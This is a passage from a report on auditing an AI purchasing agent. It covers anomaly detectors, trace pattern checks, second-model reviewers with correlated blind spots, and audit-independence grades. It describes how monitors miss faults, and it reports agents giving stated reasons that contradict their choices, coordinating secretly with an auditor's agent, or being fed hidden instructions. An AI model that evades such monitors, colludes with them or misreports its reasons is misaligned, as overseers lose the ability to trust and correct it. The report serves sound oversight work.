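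The autoencoder's 98 out of 100 on the largest ledger covers only 2.3% of that ledger's planted faults, and at least 95 of the 98 were of one type, entries with a never-used account. An auditor would have learned almost nothing about the other four types.

On the smallest ledger, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 77% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the other entries, close to the rates in the calculation above. Its precision was 40%, with 1.5% of the entries faulty. If only 0.2% were faulty, as at the manufacturer, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 8%. A supplier of detection software who quotes a precision should also state how common faults were in the test. The true precision in this experiment may have been somewhat higher, because any faults that were not planted counted as sound entries.

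When nine detectors were tested on an artificial ledger with 850 planted anomalies, 96 to 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries from five of them were legitimate, mostly rare but ordinary items such as wages, rent and utilities. Gronewald and colleagues also tested a method that learns from the auditor's verdicts after every 25 reviews. It raised the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, so the additional anomalies were mostly of types the auditor had already found.

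A company with a record of confirmed faults can train a program to recognise similar ones. Bai and Qiu (2023), in *Automatic Procurement Fraud Detection with Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on procurement records from the Chinese delivery company SF Express and tested them on more than 50,000 samples. They judged the networks useful but in need of improvement. A company that has just started using a purchasing agent has no such record, and a program trained on its employees' frauds may not recognise an agent's mistakes.

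Older reviews of US military purchase cards involve real faults, though their flags came from a mix of rules and patterns. Data mining of card purchases made in 2001 flagged 1,357 cardholders. Auditors and investigators confirmed that 182 of them, or 13%, had misused their cards, according to Steensma and Kelley's *How to Save the Taxpayers Money When They Use Government Credit Cards* (2004). Nextgov's *DOD mines data to detect abuse* (2005) reports that the flags covered 13,052 of 562,499 transactions.

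A later system was much less selective. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Army Needs to Identify Government Purchase Card High-Risk Transactions* (2012) describes software that classed 69,014 of 96,508 Army transactions, or 72%, as high-risk. Officials forwarded the 3,451 they considered most suspicious. Auditors examined 112 of these and found 17 that broke the rules, only one of which the Army had already noticed. Because the 112 were not a random sample, the 15% that broke the rules does not measure the software's precision. Neither review shows how many faults went unflagged.

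Christodoulides used real payments but had no record of which were faulty, so his method's detection rate is unknown. The method picked out about a dozen of York's 119 frequent suppliers for review, and a human check found the selected cases plausible. It can therefore help auditors decide where to look first.

### Faults that look normal

A detector with an excellent threshold will still miss some faults, because it can only measure difference from the baseline.

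#### A fault that was there from the start

Since it began work, the manufacturer's agent has favoured the first supplier listed, so its baseline already includes the overpayment. A cumulative-sum chart of the average price would stay near zero, and so would one of supplier A's share if that share had been too high from the start.

An agent's consistency makes this worse. If ten employees did the buying and one of them always chose the first supplier, the other nine would pay less and the tenth would stand out. When one agent places all 12,000 orders, there are no other buyers to compare it with. Its individual choices may vary, but its average bias can remain the same as long as its model, instructions and tools do. A detector may even flag the wrong purchase, such as an order where a manager overrode the agent and bought from a cheaper supplier, because that order differs from the rest.

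#### A fault inside the normal range

Srivastava and Paul's tests included genuine sellers that charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted. The detectors flagged 3% of these cases, a lower rate than the 6.5% of honest sessions they flagged by mistake. Among honest purchases, 14.6% also cost over 15% more than quoted, and 4.8% cost over 45% more. To catch more of the overcharging, the detectors would have had to refuse about a fifth of legitimate traffic. They did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of attack. The payments were artificial and each type had about 30 cases, so small differences between types mean little, but 3% is still a poor detection rate.

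Gronewald and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their real ledgers. When they planted milder faults, the nearest-neighbour detector found 36 fewer of them in its first 100 entries.

Sometimes two records are each normal, but the relationship between them is wrong. For example, a duplicate order can look ordinary on its own. In the artificial ledger, 20 payments referred to an unrelated earlier transaction. No detector found more than one of them in its first 1,000 entries. When the researchers compared each payment with the transaction it referred to, all 20 appeared in the first 1,000. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) likewise connected real orders, invoices and payments, and found orders that the company had paid for several times. Auditors can give a detector such comparisons as features, for example the number of days since the last order with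 the same quantity and supplier.

#### Many small overpayments

The agent overpays by an average of $30 on a $750 order, or 4%. If honest prices for the same product have a standard deviation of 10%, this overpayment is less than half a standard deviation, and no sensible threshold would flag the order.

If the prices of single orders vary randomly by 10%, the average over 3,000 orders varies by only about 0.18% (10% divided by the square root of 3,000). An average overpayment of 4% would be about 22 times that variation. But the auditor can detect the overpayment only by comparing the average with a price that does not already include it.

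### Fraud signals that assume a human buyer

Banks have long looked for behaviour that is unusual for a person, such as purchases at 3 a.m., many payments within a minute or a login from a new device. A purchasing agent works at night, can place dozens of orders at once and always connects from the same servers. Checks based on time or speed may therefore flag its orders constantly, while the device check flags nothing even when the agent is doing something wrong. The US Department of Defense's software for reviewing card purchases treated weekend and holiday purchases as a warning sign. That rule would flag about two-sevenths of the orders of an agent that bought equally every day.

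Identity checks help only if someone else is using the agent's credentials. Srivastava and Paul point out that when an authorised agent overpays a genuine seller, both parties are who they claim to be. Signals based on the agent's own spending did better in their tests, catching 90% of payments above the agent's personal limit and 89% of cases in which the amounts gradually increased.

Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, also notes in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) that most existing fraud models assume a person started the payment. Adding features such as the agent's identity and delegated spending limit to a conventional fraud model raised its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 67.5% to 69.5%. His full system, which also checks each payment against the agent's authority, detected all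 payments outside that authority but only 72% of payments by agents that an attacker had taken over. Hijacked agents are harder to detect because they may keep their usual identity and stay within their limits. All of the agent data was simulated, and real agents may behave differently.

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that criminals can use AI to produce convincing fake shops, company identities and compliance documents, and that this makes many existing fraud indicators unreliable. Visa sells protection against such fraud, and it gives no figures for how much less reliable the indicators have become.

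### Comparing with peers and outside prices

An auditor can find some of these faults by comparing the agent's purchases with other buyers' purchases instead of with its own history. If employees at the manufacturer's second factory buy the same cartridges for $25, the auditor can see that the agent's price of $26 is high, however long it has been paying that. Purchases by another company's agent may also be a useful comparison, but if that agent runs on the same model, it may have the same preference, which would make the fault look normal again.

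An auditor can use outside prices to detect an overpayment even without records of other buyers' purchases. Steensma and Kelley describe a US defence office that paid one vendor $36,000 for 9,000 flag decals it could have bought for $3,000. Staff there had been splitting purchases to stay under a $2,500 limit. If the payments to the vendor were all similar, comparing them with one another would not have exposed the overpayment, but one outside quotation would have shown that the office was paying $4 for a 33-cent decal.

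An outside price is also harder to manipulate. A seller can raise its prices slowly until the buyer's baseline includes the increase. Srivastava and Paul argue that the seller would have to change its advertised price for every buyer to shift an outside reference. Visa similarly recommends independent data sources for verifying merchants. The comparison should flag unusually low prices as well as high ones, because the fake shops that Visa describes attract agents with prices far below the market.

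The manufacturer can get comparison prices most easily from the decision traces, which contain the offers the agent rejected. If the agent asked too few suppliers, the auditor can obtain independent quotations for a sample of products. These must be for the same quantity, specification and delivery date as the agent's orders. Random errors in the quotations largely cancel out over many orders, but a consistent error does not. For example, if the quotations leave out a 4% delivery charge, an agent that always got the best price would appear to overpay by 4% on every order.

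Better price data would not help the auditor find the six orders to the removed supplier, which may have charged the usual amount, so the auditor still needs the dated supplier list. An outside price can show that the agent paid too much, but not why. To establish that the agent overpaid because of the order in which suppliers were listed, the auditor has to re-run its decisions with the suppliers rearranged.

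## Reviewing the agent's steps with pattern checks and a second AI model

Two orders for $780 can look the same in the purchase log even if the agent checked the approved supplier list before sending one and after sending the other. The decision traces show the difference, but a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 2,000 hours to read the manufacturer's 12,000 traces. A program can instead compare the steps in each trace with those in past traces, or a second AI model can read the traces and flag any that look wrong.

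### Learning the normal steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns an agent's usual steps from past traces. It needs only the order of the agent's tool calls, what the agent sent to each tool and what came back. A gateway (software between the agent and its tools) can record all of this, so an auditor can use the method even if the provider keeps the agent's instructions and internal reasoning secret.

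Suppose the manufacturer's agent has four tools, which read the request, check the stock, check the approved supplier list and submit the order. In some past traces it checked the stock before the list, and in others it did the reverse. The method then works as follows:

- It sorts the tools into levels. Reading the request always comes first, so it goes on level 1. The two checks occur in either order, so both go on level 2. Submitting the order goes on level 3.
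- It splits each past trace into short sequences with one tool from each level. Here they are request–stock–order and request–list–order.
- A language model turns each short sequence into a rule that links conditions to an action, such as "gloves, $310, supplier on the list: order without approval".
- A language model merges the rules from sequences that use the same tools and keeps the conditions that most of them share. The merged rule might cover gloves, cartridges and pump seals in orders below $5,000.
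- When a new trace arrives, the program checks whether its steps fit the levels and whether each short sequence has occurred before. It flags the trace if either answer is no. An agent that submitted an order and only then checked the supplier list would fail this test.
- If the order of the steps is normal, a language model compares the trace with the merged rule. An order for a $7,500 pump without approval would fail here, even though the agent took the usual steps.

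The splitting matters because an agent can combine the same few steps in many ways. When Liu and colleagues tested the method without it on an agent that refers patients to hospital departments, precision with the language model DeepSeek-V3 fell from 97% to 65%, and rules for separate departments were mixed together.

Splitting also has a drawback. If the agent skips the supplier check, the trace contains only request–stock–order, which has occurred many times before, so the trace would probably pass the method as Liu and colleagues describe it. The company should therefore have a separate written rule that every order needs a supplier check.

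The method also assumes that the past traces were sound. New traces can add to the patterns it has learned but never remove any, so one faulty trace in the history could cause the method to accept the same fault from then on. The auditor should remove faulty traces before building the baseline, and rebuild it when the agent's tools change.

### Results for a procurement agent

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The agent decides whether a request belongs to the equipment or the services division, whether its budget counts as small or large, and which sourcing method applies. It then submits the request through one of 48 tools. Normal traces average nine tool calls.

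The researchers generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. In 150 of the abnormal traces, an improper request or a malicious tool response led the agent into an unfamiliar sequence of steps. The other 150 followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. In one of these, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, went to the equipment division.

The researchers ran the method with five language models, all now more than a year old, and also had each model judge the traces without it:

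| Language model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, with the method | Precision, with the method | Wrong-content traces caught, with the method | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.7% | 71.3% | 76.7% | 64 of 150 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 39.0% | 86.3% | 98.9% | 109 of 150 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 130 of 150 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3% | 93.0% | 88.3% | 129 of 150 | 12% |
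| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 130 of 150 | 7% |

The method caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. The models differed on the traces with wrong content, where a language model has to judge whether a purchase makes sense.

The last column is calculated from the published figures. With DeepSeek-V3, the method had a detection rate of 0.933, so it caught 280 of the 300 abnormal traces. At a precision of 0.930, those 280 were among about 301 flagged traces, so about 21 flags were wrong. The published accuracy of 0.932 fits these numbers only if the test included 300 normal traces rather than all 1,300. The false alarm rate was therefore about 21 in 300, or 7%.

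Half of the test traces were abnormal, compared with one in 500 of the manufacturer's orders. As with the anomaly detectors, precision falls sharply when faults are this rare. At the DeepSeek-V3 rates, the manufacturer would get about 22 correct flags and 840 false ones, a precision of under 3%. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 215 hours. These figures are again calculated, not test results.

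Gemini-2.0-Flash would suit the manufacturer better, although it missed more faults in the test. At its test rates, it would produce about 21 correct flags and 120 false ones, which would take 35 hours to check. But its 1% false alarm rate is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be close to 3%, which would mean about 350 false flags.

Even 22 correct flags may be too high an estimate, because the manufacturer's faults differ from those in the test. A duplicate order can have a trace that looks normal on its own. If the agent read an out-of-date supplier list, its orders to the removed supplier would also look normal. Like the anomaly detectors, the method would treat the preference for the first supplier listed as normal.

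Liu and colleagues also tried the method at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Testers planted 140 faults in the agent's sequences of steps, and the method caught 132 of them, or 94%. The researchers do not report how many normal traces it flagged there, so the trial does not show how much checking reviewers would have to do.

### Asking a second model to read the traces

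A pattern check flags an unfamiliar step even if there was a good reason for it. A second language model, here called the reviewer, can read the request and the steps together and judge whether the steps make sense for that request.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of published traces from agents doing office tasks. The agents could edit files, browse internal websites and message simulated colleagues, some of whom pressed them to do something unsafe. The reviewer read the task, the agent's recent steps and the next action, and rated that action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones counted as a detection.

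Reviewing every action is expensive, so the researchers also tried simple rules for selecting which actions to review. A rule can flag one risky action or a combination, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something outside the company. For a purchasing agent, a useful rule might flag a change to a supplier's bank details followed by a payment. A language model refined the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using mistakes from practice runs.

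The final test had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI providers usually charge:

| Actions reviewed | Unsafe runs detected | False alarm rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selected by the refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

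The refined rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but also led to fewer detections. The false alarm rates are based on eight and four runs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The reviewer did less well in an earlier check on 74 other runs that the researchers had set aside for validation. With the refined rules, it detected 78.0% of the unsafe runs but wrongly flagged eight of the 33 safe ones (24.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to harmless runs that repeatedly received suspicious ratings. A company should therefore measure the false alarm rate on its own traces before deciding how many people it needs to check the flags.

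The detection rate also calls for caution. Fourteen of the 59 detections with the refined rules happened only because the AI provider's safety filter refused to process the trace, which the researchers counted as a detection. Without those refusals, the rate would be at least 55.6%. A duplicate order for pump seals is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so the lower figure may be a better guide for purchases. The researchers also used only runs to which an automatic check and another AI model gave the same classification, safe or unsafe, which probably removed many difficult cases.

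When the reviewer received every action, it caught ten unsafe runs that it missed under the refined rules. In five of them, the rules did not select the relevant action. In the other five, the reviewer received the action but rated it too leniently, which broader rules would not fix.

The manufacturer would benefit more from saving staff time than from saving tokens. If the test's rates applied to its orders, reviewing every action would produce about 20 correct flags and 1,410 false ones, while the refined rules would produce about 17 and 710. At 15 minutes per flag, the rules would save about 177 hours of checking per quarter. They would also save nearly 400 million tokens, worth about $1,200 at an assumed price of $3 per million.

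Zhang and colleagues designed the reviewer to run before the agent acts, so it can also block an action. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it caught all 20 attacks and wrongly flagged none of the 20 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the actual rate of false alarms could still be above 10%. The design assumes that an attacker cannot alter the traces, which is one reason to make the logs tamper-evident.

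### Why similar models miss the same faults

A reviewer is most useful when it catches what the agent missed. Suppose a supplier's message falsely claims that the company has already agreed to a price increase, and the agent treats the claim as true. A reviewer that runs on the same model may make the same mistake, because it has the same training and weaknesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture did so substantially more often. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often in these cases, so using better models will not necessarily prevent shared errors.

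Using a reviewer model from another vendor probably helps, but it does not make the reviewer independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those models are old, and some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors in grading work against written criteria, even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

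A test on computer code shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a shared vendor. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a strong model from the same vendor as the code's author caught only 4 of 110 faults, while the usual reviewer caught 33. But the strong model also flagged correct code less often, so it may have been more lenient overall. The paper leaves open whether the shared vendor was the cause. A company that compares reviewers should look at their false alarms as well as the faults they catch.

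The agent should also not review its own work in the same session. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors in someone else's text. The benchmark's measure of this gap averaged 64.5% across the models. Giving the trace to a separate session as another system's work should reduce this problem, but the reviewer would still have any blind spots from its training.

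#### Calculating how often both miss

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the chance that an agent and its reviewer both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + *ρ* × √(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ))

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the agent misses the fault, *p*ᵦ is the chance that the reviewer misses it, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and only the first part remains.

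Suppose suppliers send 1,000 misleading messages, and the agent and the reviewer would each be fooled by 10% of them. The agent falls for 100 messages. How many of these the reviewer catches depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Caught by the reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 91 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, so an accuracy figure from its vendor does not show how much the reviewer would add to a particular agent.

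The same problem limits what a company gains by adding reviewers. If every pair of *n* reviewers has the same correlation *ρ*, the group is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44, the value in the second row. Those judges were rating AI-generated text rather than auditing purchases, so the figure is only a rough guide.

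A company can estimate the correlation between its own agent's errors and the reviewer's by planting faults in a test system. Suppose it plants 200 misleading messages. The agent falls for 40, the reviewer fails to recognise 40, and 26 messages fool both, so the reviewer catches only 14 of the 40 that fooled the agent. If the errors were unrelated, only about eight messages would fool both. The formula gives a correlation of (0.13 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.56.

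### Grading how independent an audit is

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an audit's independence on a scale of 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the agent, and how well the evidence is protected.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Components shared with the agent | Protection of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
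| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that certifies which program produced them |

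The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's own account. If a vendor does not disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. A named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must sign it.

#### The procurement case

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and goods-received notes and reports any mismatch. The agent can fail in four ways: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note can make it ignore a mismatch, it can overlook a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator can rewrite its log afterwards, or it can secretly coordinate with the auditor's agent to hide a problem.

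They then calculate how likely an audit is to find and report a fault that the agent missed. The grades below are in the order control, components and evidence:

| Audit | Grades | Supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
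| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, other vendors' models and an ordinary program, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, other vendors' models and an ordinary program, certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% comes from three assumptions. The agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults, 90% of the reviewer's misses share a cause with the agent's, and the internal team reports 60% of what the reviewer finds. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. The reviewer misses 90 of these for the same reason and catches, on average, 9.9 of the other ten. The team reports 60% of those 9.9, so 5.9 of the agent's 100 misses are reported.

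Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these values rather than measuring them. If the shared part of the misses ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. This result also covers only the reviewer's contribution, not any testing by the human team. The manufacturer therefore cannot conclude that an internal audit would find only 6% of its faults, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against using their figures as expected detection rates.

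The zeros in the second row follow from the assumption that a rewritten log or secret coordination leaves nothing to find unless the records are tamper-evident, so they do not depend on the 90% and 60%.

The figures for the duplicate invoice in the last two rows are probably too high because they assume that an ordinary matching program catches every such duplicate, so the only losses come from what the team fails to report. But the manufacturer's approximate matching missed two of its ten. An ordinary program does not share the language model's weaknesses, but it can check only what its rules cover.

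On these assumptions, an internal team that uses another vendor's models and protects its evidence does better against a misleading note from a supplier than an outside firm that uses the agent's model family. This is plausible, but it depends on how much changing vendors reduces the problems that both the agent and the reviewing model miss, which nobody has measured for purchasing audits.

The lowest-grade rule can also mislead. The internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has an overall grade of 1, but even on the team's weakest type of fault, it does better than an audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2, by 51.6% to 45.8%. An audit report should therefore give all three grades.

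#### An objection to the floor on missed faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model also implies that adding similar reviewers soon stops helping. It assumes that all reviewers sharing certain components with the agent miss some of the same faults, so adding more of these reviewers can't reduce the share of missed faults below a fixed floor. That floor is 9.0% of all faults for reviewers from the agent's own model family and 4.6% for reviewers from other vendors. The 4.6% figure comes from the study of nine AI judges.

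Taiko Toeda, who repeated the calculations, objected that data on pairs of reviewers cannot establish such a floor. The same data would fit a model in which faults vary in difficulty and none is certain to defeat everyone. The two explanations give the same results for one or two reviewers and then diverge:

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed by all, with a floor | Faults missed by all, with varying difficulty |
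|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now describe 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data. The difference affects whether a third reviewer is worth paying for. It would be almost useless if there is a floor, but would catch about a third of the faults the first two missed if faults vary in difficulty. To find out which is closer to the truth, a company would have to test at least three reviewers on the same planted faults.

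More reviewers would also raise more false alarms, which the model does not include. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5.9% of sound orders and their errors are unrelated, three reviewers would together wrongly flag about 17% of them, or roughly 2,000 of the manufacturer's orders. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate wherever they have measured both.

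### What audit regulators expect

Financial audit regulators have begun to publish guidance for auditors who use AI. A company reviewing its own purchasing agent faces the same problems, although the guidance does not apply to that review.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance in March 2026, and FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator in the world. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes three risks to the quality of an audit, each of which could affect the manufacturer:

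- The AI tool's output may be wrong. For example, the reviewer could miss an order to a removed supplier.
- People may misuse an output that is correct. An auditor could treat "no flags" as proof that there were no faults.
- The audit method may be inadequate even if the tool works and staff use it as intended. A company could let the reviewer replace the comparison with bank statements, which no review of existing traces can do.

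The FRC also warns that small errors can grow as one component passes its output to another. The auditor should therefore give the reviewer the original trace where possible, rather than another model's summary.

India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without doing their own evaluation, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*. The regulator also wants closer scrutiny of an agent that selects and tests audit samples than of a simple translation tool. In the UK, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 FRC review of the six largest audit firms, which found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

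Both regulators hold the human auditor responsible for the conclusion. A recent KPMG trial suggests why the work still needs human supervision. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that the firm used more than 100 AI agents to audit a listed UK company alongside its normal audit. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents sometimes went into more depth than the accountants, but a person had to step in when one failed to match regulations to the company's documents. KPMG did not rely on the trial when it signed off the accounts, and the article gives no error rates.

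The Irish Times also reports an FRC warning that using insights from AI agents to advise clients could threaten auditors' independence. An audit firm that reviewed the manufacturer's traces might be tempted to recommend suppliers or rewrite the agent's instructions. At the next audit, it would be judging purchases that resulted from its own advice.

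## Reading the agent's stated reasons

The manufacturer's agent wrote that supplier A "offers reliable quality and prompt delivery". An auditor can check that claim against the offers in the trace. It is harder to tell whether it explains the agent's choice, because a language model's choices do not come from rules that anyone can read.

### What "decision logic" means for a language model

Part of an agent's decision logic is as readable as a conventional program's code. The company can read the agent's instructions, which might be to choose "the best value", and the code of its tools, which fixes the order in which offers appear. It can also read the line in the policy check that compares each total with $5,000. The auditor should start with these readable parts, because they may explain a fault by themselves. If the supplier search puts advertisers at the top or drops every offer after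 the twentieth, the auditor can see that in its code.

The rest of the logic is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, has about 117 billion of them. A tendency such as choosing the first supplier would be spread across many weights rather than stored in one as a rule, so a company could have all the weights and still have no rule to compare with its purchasing policy.

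### What a customer can obtain

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, or simply the reasoning, and it is separate from the explanation that the agent gives at the end. Customers differ in how much of this they can see:

| Evidence | What it is | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Final explanation | The stated reason that accompanies the order | Any company that asks for one and logs it |
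| Summary of the reasoning | A shortened version of the intermediate steps | Customers of some providers, if they switch it on |
| Full reasoning | All the intermediate steps | Mostly companies that use open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes text | Companies that run an open-weight model themselves |

*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, says that no setting returns the full reasoning of Claude models. Customers can receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so a company that never changes the setting pays for the reasoning but has none to audit. Each response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer can't read. Some recent models may also refuse a request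 to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. A request to justify a purchase asks for less, but the company should test that its agent answers it.

Access to models' reasoning used to be wider. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that developers withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They want developers to give qualified third parties access and to publish five indicators of how well outsiders can monitor the reasoning. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each failed to report all five, and that most of the published figures came from private tests that others would struggle to repeat.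 A purchasing company therefore has little way to check a provider's assurance that its model's reasoning is trustworthy.

Some purchases come with no reasoning. Anthropic notes that a model may skip it for a simple request. If the developer forces the model to call a tool, such as one that submits orders, the response can also begin with the call and contain no reasoning. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested a model called Jev that returns the probability of choosing each product and generates no text, so any stated reason for its choices would have to come from another program.

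### Checking a reason against the trace

Whatever produced a stated reason, the auditor can test what it claims:

- Separate the facts it cites, such as a delivery time, from the criterion it applies, such as fastest delivery.
- Look for each fact in the inputs that the agent had read before it chose. If a fact appears nowhere, the agent may have invented it.
- Check the fact against an outside record, such as the supplier's quotation.
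- Apply the criterion to every offer that met the request and see which supplier it picks.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 20 bearings from supplier A and writes that it chose A "for the fastest delivery, at three days". The trace contains these offers, in this order:

| Supplier | Price per bearing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A | $62 | 3 days |
| B | $60 | 2 days |
| C | $64 | 5 days |

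The search results and A's order confirmation both list the three-day delivery time, so the agent cited an accurate fact. But B was the fastest supplier and charged $2 less per bearing, so by ordering from A the company paid $40 more and waited a day longer. An auditor who had checked only the cited fact would have found no problem with the order.

The auditor should first look for an innocent explanation. B's two days might have been the time to dispatch, or B might have had only ten bearings in stock. If the trace supports neither, the stated reason contradicts the evidence, but the auditor still doesn't know why the agent chose A. The agent may have misread the delivery times or favoured A because it was at the top of the list.

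The reason for the cartridge order fails less obviously. "Prompt delivery" was true of A, but all three suppliers offered the same date, so delivery could not have been a reason to choose A over the others. If the search results contained only prices and dates, nothing in the trace supported "reliable quality." The auditor should record that claim as unsupported rather than false, since A's cartridges may well be reliable.

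A trace can at least show what information reached the agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a shopping agent compared headphones. The agent's notes on one pair recorded a price of $38.99, a 70% rating from two reviews and a warning that the buyer could not return them. If the agent had bought that pair, missing information about returns would not have been a plausible explanation.

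The manufacturer could avoid reading most of its agent's 12,000 reasons by making the agent choose one criterion from a fixed list and record every offer's value on that criterion. A program could then test every order against the recorded values.

For the orders that still need a human or AI reviewer, it helps to hide the agent's choice until the reviewer has applied the criterion, because a fluent explanation can make a poor choice look sensible. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a similar precaution before a purchase. A second model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether that information is good enough evidence that the product resolves the concern. If not, the agent can only ask the shopper to confirm.

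#### Why a consistent reason proves little

An agent could usually cite a true advantage of the supplier it chose, even if that advantage didn't cause the choice. Suppose there are three suppliers and five criteria, such as price, delivery, rating, distance and warranty. If the rankings on these criteria are unrelated, the chance that a given supplier is best on at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%.

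The auditor can compare the agent's stated reasons across orders. An agent that cites price whenever the first supplier is cheapest, and delivery speed whenever the first supplier is fastest, may be choosing its criterion to justify that supplier. Requiring the agent to state its criterion before it sees any offers would make this harder.

Shopping agents do contradict their own reasoning. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes tests that gave agents a value to follow, such as sustainability. The agents named the value in their reasoning, identified products that fitted it and weighed the trade-offs, but they often chose an option that was merely convenient, particularly when the page highlighted certain items, discounts or promotion badges.

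### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer by planting an influence and looking for it in the text. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

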